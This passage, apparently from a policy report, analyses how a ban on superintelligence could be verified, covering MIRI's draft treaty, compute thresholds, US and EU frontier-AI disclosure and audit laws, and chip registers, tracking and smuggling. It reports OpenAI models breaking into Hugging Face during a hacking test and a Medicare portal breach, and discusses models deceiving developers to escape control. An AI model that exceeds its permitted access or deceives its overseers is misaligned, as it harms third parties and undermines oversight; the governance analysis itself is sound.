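But the Council would have to approve every challenge inspection unanimously. As long as the United States and China are its only members, each could block any inspection on its own territory. A suspicious site in Brazil would therefore be easier to inspect than one in Nevada or Sichuan, although the United States and China are the most likely to have a large secret project. MIRI's draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it.

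If one government vetoed an inspection, the other would still have its own intelligence, and the refusal would probably make it more suspicious. It could then turn to sanctions or, as a last resort, force. An inspection could settle a false alarm with less harm than either, so requiring the suspect's consent is a real weakness. However, two nuclear powers may not accept a stronger right to inspect.

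### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues are fairly open about the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. The agreement would also hurt the AI industry and financial markets. Governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in known places and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, even for liberty, because one to ten people might come to control a superintelligence. Readers who think superintelligence is far off will find this unconvincing, because the surveillance would start now to avert a remote danger.

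They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover a spellchecker. A more important weakness is that the draft mainly restricts training and leaves inference largely alone, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. If a model can do such research, every large data centre must be inspected to see what it is using the model for, which they consider much harder than spotting a new training run. They think their plan would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when it came out, and that each year of delay weakens it.

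The historical precedents are also limited evidence. According to the paper, an earlier treaty with a similar clause shows that governments can agree to one, but not that it will stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The paper also raises the possibility that leaders who fear a secret project is close to success will decide it is safer to abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves.

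### Looser limits

Three other plans, all from 2025, set different limits. *Keep the Future Human*, by Future of Life Institute head Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, propose licensing large AI projects and banning only the largest. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for compute.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these plans with MIRI's draft and four studies of verification methods. It sorts the measures in all eight by the problem each is meant to solve. The three problems are escape from control (misuse of chips that inspectors already know about), uncontrolled acquisition (newly made chips that never reach a monitored site), and hidden capacity (existing chips that nobody has declared). For each of the four full plans, the table gives the limits and the number of types of measure, counted from the paper's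 tables.

| | MIRI's draft | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above (FLOP) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Approval or licence needed above (FLOP) | 10^22 | None given | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Hardware regulated above | 16 H100s | None given | About 100 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
| Measures against escape (of 15) | 11 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
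| Measures against uncontrolled acquisition (of 11) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Measures against hidden capacity (of 8) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The proposed ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid any more models of that size, whereas Aguirre and Miotti would let a licensed developer use up to 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. A training run that large would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than seven months. These authors evidently disagree about where the danger begins, and no experiment has settled the question.

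A higher limit is easier for inspectors to enforce, because a violation takes more hardware, which is harder to conceal. The hardware and training limits also have to be set in relation to each other. Under Miotti's plan, hardware just below the licensing level would need about six years to complete a training run that required a licence. Under Aguirre's, it would need about seven and a half months, so a patient developer would have a better chance of avoiding the licence.

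The plans also differ in their methods. Miotti's plan would require a new licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, which is sensible but means that inspectors must measure capability. Suppliers of computing power would have to verify their customers' identities. Aguirre's plan relies partly on cryptographic proofs, which could let a developer show what it had trained without handing over the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have chips run only while they held a valid licence. If that worked, a pause would require little more than refusing to renew the licences.

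In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly take a similar approach. They argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit.

### The problem that gets least attention

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, six include tracking of chip production, and six include satellite surveillance. Only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. The proposals are not independent of one another, so their overlap is less significant than it would otherwise be. For example, Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of three of the eight.

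Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus more on escape than on acquisition or hidden capacity. Across all eight proposals, their tables record 56 entries for escape, 34 for acquisition and 30 for hidden capacity. These totals overstate the difference because the tables list 15 types of measure against escape and only 8 against hidden capacity. As a share of possible entries, escape and hidden capacity are both at 47 percent, and acquisition is lowest at 39 percent.

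Excluding the four studies of verification methods changes the results. The four full plans contain 45 percent of the possible measures against escape, 41 percent of those against acquisition and 28 percent of those against hidden capacity. Two of these plans have no measures against hidden capacity. These counts don't measure quality, and one excellent satellite programme may be worth more than three weak rules. But a plan with no method for finding undeclared chips can control only the chips that people declare.

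Koopmanschap and Barten also expect hidden capacity to become unmanageable first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They are more confident about dealing with escape, because inspectors who cannot tell what the chips at a known site are doing can always have the power cut. If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began. However, their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is a large omission for a treaty between those two countries.

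### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their draft all at once, and they sketch a six-stage path as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. First, the United States and China would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, notify each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and the data centres behind them. In the third, they would negotiate and jointly test verification methods. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages would involve learning to build superintelligence safely and then building it. MIRI's draft therefore proposes a very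 long pause, unlike the American bill, which proposes a permanent ban.

Proposals from American and Chinese security experts in September 2026 fit the early stages. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* attributes them to Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both take part in a long-running dialogue between the two countries. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for different practices.

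These are rules about using AI, so a country could obey all of them and still build a superintelligence. They are also hard to verify. Sisson notes that the victim of an AI-driven attack might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered it or a system had malfunctioned. A hotline would help with that problem even if neither side could verify what the other said.

Official diplomacy has gone about as far. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts that AI was one of the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that September. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, but made no provision for verification or enforcement. The channel resembles the secure lines in MIRI's second stage, but the agreement includes nothing like the annual reports, which would give each side something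 to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a group of twelve researchers, draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore how far they could verify each other's commitments on AI.

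## What must AI developers already report, and who checks it?

No government has banned superintelligence, but several require AI developers to disclose information about their most powerful models. The most relevant laws are those of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. Legislators wrote them to reduce the risk of disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks, so the laws mostly regulate safety practices and leave companies free to choose what they research. A verification body could still use much of the information disclosed. The table summarizes these laws as of December 2026.

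| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Who receives it, and who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Commission's powers since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Reaching the threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
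| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, critical incidents within 15 days | The public and the Office of Emergency Services; no outside audit | $1 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nobody; developers may volunteer for assessment | Nothing compulsory | Independent verification organisations and registered auditors | None for staying out |
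| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also owners and contacts | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services; no outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus an audit report | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general; an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

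### Europe's threshold

The EU has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The pause in the American ban bill begins at the same threshold. Under the EU Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan training runs this large well in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before the model is trained.

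The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, ask for access to the source code, and order the developer to take the model off the market.

But the Act regulates products, and it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company that builds a model purely for its own research, and never offers it to Europeans, generally doesn't have to notify the Commission, as it would if it planned to sell the model in Europe.

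### The American template

The three American states use much the same rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an emerging common approach. The rules cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training. The count includes any further training a developer adds to an existing model, so two companies cannot stay below the threshold by training the same model in turn.

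A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines such a risk as a foreseeable one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model poses this risk.

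Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In California, they must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In New York, developers can use a different schedule only if the state's office agrees to it.

Amendments made California's law less strict before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal models confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law requires no independent audits, but an earlier version required them annually, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

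New York adds something like a register of developers. Large developers must file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement need not list data centres or chips, which an inspector would want to know about first. The law also creates an office that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers' duties may become more detailed.

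The American fines are small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk a $1 million fine for a first violation in New York, or 0.002 percent of that revenue. In Europe, it could be fined $1.5 billion. The American fine would do little to deter a company that regarded superintelligence as the most valuable product in history.

### What an Illinois auditor can find out

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

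Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The audit report must cover whether the company substantially complied with the law, how its internal controls work, and what information the auditor reviewed. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also request the report, but the company can redact their copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

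The audit mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. Suppose the framework allows AI systems to run experiments on new training methods without human approval. If the company follows it, the auditor has to report that the company complied, even if the experiments are bringing the company much closer to superintelligence. She might well notice this, because the framework has to cover the risks of internal use. But the law doesn't require her to report research progress, and her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling anyone.

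### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose in 2028 a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, decides not to release it, and uses thousands of copies of it for AI research. ControlAI's draft bill would treat this as a serious crime, but existing laws would require the company to disclose little of it.

New York and Illinois would have the company's name, owners and contact details. They would get no report on the new model, because a company has to publish one only when it deploys a model, that is, makes it available to someone else. The Commission would probably receive nothing either. An auditor in Illinois would check whether the company had kept to its framework.

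The summaries of internal risks would be the best source. If the company had assessed whether its model might escape control, the states would receive a summary. However, faster AI research is not a catastrophic risk under the American definition, which requires a path to mass casualties or enormous damage. A company could therefore truthfully report that its safeguards were adequate without mentioning that its research was moving five times as fast.

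The same gap affects what the public knows about AI systems that do AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. It adds that the new transparency laws do not focus on signs of progress in automating research.

A start-up that sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence could reveal even less. Without revenue, it would not need a framework, summaries of internal risk or an auditor, however many chips its investors had paid for. The laws do not cover smaller experiments at all. The hypothetical company that halves the cost of training using eight chips would use about one fifty-thousandth of the compute that triggers the American rules.

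### Incidents that go unreported, or arrive late

The laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents. In New York and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" can be a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

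The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. That conclusion may be too definite, because the models were taking a hacking test rather than a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a regulator could argue that the rule on deception applied. OpenAI could reply that the models had exploited weak security without deceiving anyone, or that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. A duty this open to argument is not very reliable when the company makes the first decision about whether to report.

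The deadline also depends on when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published that August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. Even if the New York law had been in force and covered the incident, a report on the 23rd, ten days after the attack ended, could have been on time.

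OpenAI was also late in notifying Australia of a breach of the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The American state laws would have been little help, because they require a developer to tell a state office, not the victim or a foreign government. New York's office may choose to pass reports to other governmental bodies, but the recipients named in the Illinois law are all American. A break-in at a health portal can also be serious for patients without killing anyone or costing a billion dollars, in which case it would not count as a critical incident. Under a treaty, a similar delay could matter more, because the other governments would have less time to respond.

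Employees may report problems that their company does not. Illinois forbids retaliation against staff who report a substantial danger or a violation, and large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company. These protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a secret training project might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

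### What companies have agreed to voluntarily

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before releasing them, ExecutiveGov reported. The government can then test a model before criminals get it. But the process covers models planned for public release, so it would not apply to a company's strongest model if the company kept it for research.

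The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, goes further into how companies are run. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is not legally binding, so a company could withdraw or interpret it loosely. An external auditor might uncover work on superintelligence if she could examine research plans and the use of computing power, but probably not if she only checked that the company had controls and that its board discussed them.

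Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of visiting occasionally. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Of all the arrangements so far, embedded evaluators have the best chance of noticing forbidden research, because they could see a project change from week to week. Evaluators who can read experiment logs and talk to researchers might learn of a new training method within days, but those who can only test the models the company shows them are still studying finished products. They also need a way to tell the government what they find. No law yet guarantees any of this, and the companies can change the terms.

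California has passed two laws to support independent auditing of AI. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. These organisations must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess, but no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The registry would give the state a list of auditors to draw on if it later made audits compulsory. Just after the signing, MLex (2026) called the two laws a first step towards audit requirements.

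Companies sometimes disclose more than anyone has asked them to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how AI was speeding up the company's own research, and argued that transparency about risks and incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient" because the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing. A ban would depend on this kind of information, but OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish it, and can stop publishing at any time.

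### Disclosing automated research

The Institute for Progress wants such disclosures to become normal. It published its proposals in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called for an international effort to make it possible to slow automated AI research deliberately. The institute does not propose a ban. It wants governments to be able to move people and chips away from the riskiest research if that research crosses a danger threshold. It lists five kinds of information that would help:

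- how AI is improving in general, including how much of the progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods
- how well AI systems perform the tasks involved in AI research, such as designing experiments or chips
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how each company manages the risks of doing so, and what has gone wrong
- how each company wants its models to behave, as set out in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec

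Data on each company's own research would be the most useful for a ban on superintelligence. The institute suggests that companies disclose how often people review the work of AI systems, how computing power is divided between experiments designed by people and by AI, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Suppose a company reported that the share of experiments designed by AI had risen from 10 to 70 percent in a year, while human reviews had fallen by half. Inspectors would have reason to visit that company first, although the figures would not prove that it was close to superintelligence.

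Yet the institute would leave this part voluntary. It asks Congress to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, and to strengthen protection for whistleblowers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues, explains the criteria behind them. A measure should have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless, and it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. These criteria are sensible for a government that is unsure about the danger. But a voluntary rule is less useful to a government enforcing a ban, because a company with something to hide will not disclose it. The rule might still help a little if nearly everyone else published, because the one silent company would then stand out.

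Some bills in Congress would make parts of this compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential federal reports on the risks of internal models and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, is more relevant to superintelligence. It would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The phrase "when unprompted" could weaken the rule considerably, because a company might argue that its model was only following instructions to do research.

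Amodei has proposed compulsory testing of models by qualified outsiders before release, with automated research among the four risks they should test for. The tests would show what a model can do, but not what the company has been using it for. The institute's proposal to place government staff inside frontier companies would help reveal that use. The staff would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing centre, and would learn directly about major research projects and internal models. The institute wants the centre to have at least $84 million a year.

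### Cost, secrecy and dependence

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations object that there are too few people to carry out compulsory AI audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said that it lacked common standards, professional rules and resources for such complex work. They have a point, because an auditor of a frontier laboratory needs to understand both auditing and the training of very large models, and the companies already employ many of the people who understand the training. A weak audit can also do more harm than no audit if it reassures people without good reason.

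Supporters can reply that few firms will train auditors until somebody has to hire them. The X Radio reported that Illinois lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The delay gives the profession some time to grow. Few companies would also have to pay for an audit. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost the smallest of them 0.4 percent of its revenue, and the largest a far smaller share. A treaty that required inspectors in every sizeable data centre would cost much more.

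Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the information that would reveal progress towards superintelligence is often the most valuable information a company has. A new training method may be worth billions to a rival. The Illinois rules on note-taking and reading documents on site make leaks less likely, but auditors can still remember what they read. The institute argues that most companies at the frontier, including those in China, already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them would reveal little. It thinks the public interest in data about each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns, but accepts that some breakthroughs should stay secret. For those, a confidential report to the government would be safer than publication, but it would give foreign governments no evidence that the company was obeying a treaty.

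The third objection is that auditors may depend on the companies they audit. Illinois forbids auditors and companies to have a financial interest in each other, and it does not let payment depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. There are so few large developers that losing one client could ruin a small audit firm. The law does not require companies to change auditors periodically, and the state does not assign auditors.

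In its policy framework, Anthropic proposes that the government fund evaluators directly or arrange a common fund, so that they do not rely on any one developer. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators, and would generally let them publish criticism that leaves out confidential details. If developers pay into a common fund, much of its money still comes from the industry, but no single company can punish an unwelcome report by cancelling a contract.

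The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have a federal centre license auditors, receive their results, and suspend or remove those who broke the rules. An auditor who overlooked a violation to please one client would therefore risk losing all her clients. Large developers would need an audit twice a year and have to give auditors timely access to staff and unredacted records.

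## How could AI chips be counted and tracked?

None of these reporting laws requires a developer to report how many AI chips it has or where they are. MIRI's draft treaty would require a register of both. The United States has already had to try something similar, because it restricts sales of advanced chips to China and wants to know whether they get there anyway.

### Why chips?

Training a frontier model requires thousands of AI chips. These chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. They are also expensive, with ten thousand H100s costing about $310 million at 2025 prices. The table shows the bottlenecks that Koopmanschap and Barten list, plus what Scher and colleagues add about chip design.

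| Stage | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, for the vast majority of AI chips |
| Making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only supplier |
| Fabricating the processor | TSMC, for almost all advanced processors |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory that feeds it data | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging processor and memory together | Mainly TSMC; nobody else matches its scale |

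Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. If monitoring failed, governments could stop production. China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain, and its plants would need the same monitoring.

The INF treaty of 1987 let arms inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a briefcase, so monitoring the gates of a chip plant would achieve much less, and inspectors would have to count chips on the production line. AI chips have large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors could tell them from the phone chips made in some of the same plants.

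### The life of one chip

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip for a data centre in Malaysia, and both places follow MIRI's draft. Monitoring begins with the fabrication of the processor and memory, and continues as they are packaged together, tested and built into a server. By then the chip has a serial number. An advanced AI chip also contains a secret cryptographic key that can be used to verify its identity electronically.

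The technical body must receive notice of the planned shipment at least 14 days ahead and approve it. It would normally approve a sale between members and refuse a sale to a non-member. The two governments and the body agree on the route, who has custody of the chip, and how the buyer confirms receipt. Inspectors may watch the transfer.

Once the data centre has installed the chip, Malaysia enters it in the register with its type, location, serial number and connections to other chips. Every member must update its register at least every 90 days, and inspectors compare the entries with what they find on site. The register doesn't include clusters too small to fall under the 16-chip rule.

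When a chip breaks or its owner replaces it, it still counts as a working chip until somebody has destroyed it under supervision and the technical body has a certificate of its destruction. Nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could write off a thousand chips as broken and repair them elsewhere.

Today's records are much less complete. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe them in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published in August 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders or distributors, who often pass them on to small resellers around the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has licence applications and shipping declarations. These records show the total number of chips exporters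 have sent to a place over the years, which may differ greatly from the number there now. Only data centres in a special authorisation scheme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Nvidia generally isn't liable for what a reseller does with a chip unless it knew of the reseller's plans. American law still binds foreign resellers, but BIS may need help from their governments to see the resellers' records. People can also forge invoices. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate document checks as a weak method that works only against fairly unsophisticated smugglers.

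No central register of AI chips exists yet, but one would make forgery harder because officials could compare different owners' claims. If data centres in Johor and Bangkok reported the same serial number, at least one report would be wrong.

### Is the chip where the register puts it?

The simplest check is to send inspectors, who only need to examine a random sample of the chips. If 5 percent of a large data centre's registered chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose.

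Inspectors also have to make sure that the chips they count are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the servers had already left for China when the inspection took place, and had been replaced with non-working dummies bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Because stickers are weak evidence, inspectors should check that the machines run and, ideally, use the chips' secret keys to verify their identities.

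Video calls can replace some costly travel to sites. The auditor tells an employee with a camera where to walk and which rack to open, and may ask the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable instructions make it hard to pass off a recording as live video, but they work less well against software that generates fake video in real time. The auditor also can't touch anything. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and site visits as highly effective.

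They give the same high rating to an untested idea, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The disruption would be small. Engineers at one American computing centre with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. A smuggler might still fly a chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in two days, but would have to do so for every chip BIS requested. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the collection point would presumably have to be somewhere other than an American embassy.

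### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can also help show where it is by answering a message quickly. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

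Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

- 5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. For a server in Singapore, this result would rule out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply to a server in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would rule out China only if it arrived within roughly one and a half milliseconds. Replies to several servers can narrow the area further.

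A slow reply proves almost nothing about a chip's location, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have deliberately sent the signal on a longer route. Making a distant chip look close is harder, because no signal can travel faster than light. But many systems would estimate distance from the speed of ordinary internet traffic, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a private high-speed line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Radio links are also faster than fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would stretch the circle in the example to 1,500 kilometres.

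Even a fast, genuine reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is near the landmark server. A smuggler who extracted the key could use a small device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China, or could fake the measurements by taking control of the server. The method can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, and it doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

Measuring delay is cheap, however. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to write the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The higher annual figure is the price of about 400 H100s. Engineers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay as a continuous alarm, video for periodic checks, and visits for risky exports or when something looks wrong. They think all these methods could be used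 within about a year. BIS could not do the work alone, even with the $450 million budget the Trump administration has requested for 2027, so their plan relies heavily on exporters and private auditors. There is no system for accrediting such auditors yet.

### The chips already sold

Even a perfect system for tracking new chips would miss millions already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, and could identify the facilities that housed about 3 million, or about 15 percent of the total.

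The percentage is low partly because Epoch looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources. A government could ask the owners of the traced chips where they keep them. The other 4.5 million chips would be harder to locate. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

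Those million chips are unlikely to be in one place, but a violator would need far fewer. Scher and colleagues calculate that ten thousand of the chips, if they are about as fast as H100s, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in about 1.2 days.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They are replying to people who think the old stock hardly matters because new production will soon far exceed it. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 20 million or 200 million. The cluster's chips will age, but the low replacement rate at the American computing centre suggests that many would keep working for years.

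The same authors argue that governments can't rely on voluntary registration to track AI chips, because Washington and Beijing distrust each other and some owners would refuse. Tracking software wouldn't solve the problem, since owners could decline to install the update. Inspectors who don't know where the chips are also can't make the physical checks that the rest of the draft depends on.

Registration would therefore be compulsory for every cluster above the limit, and the declarations would be compared with several years of sales records. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and the server makers would have to provide their records. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a seller that kept records. Foreign inspectors could examine samples, which would expose fewer trade secrets than handing over all the records. To encourage cooperation, governments could buy chips outright,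 subsidise electricity at monitored sites, and buy broken chips at a lower price before repairers did.

The treaty's timetable looks optimistic. Its text gives countries 120 days to find and gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. But the schedule in an appendix on implementation is to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day, those of 100 by the hundredth, and those of 16 only in the second year. The appendix's schedule is more believable, because small clusters are more numerous and harder to notice.

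### What export controls have shown so far

Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already reached China illegally. The wide range shows how poor the records are. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report on Mangalorean.com. At 2025 prices, $100 million buys about 3,200 H100s, which is 200 times the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

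Smugglers often move chips through third countries. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A year later, the Commerce Department added to its list of restricted firms Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

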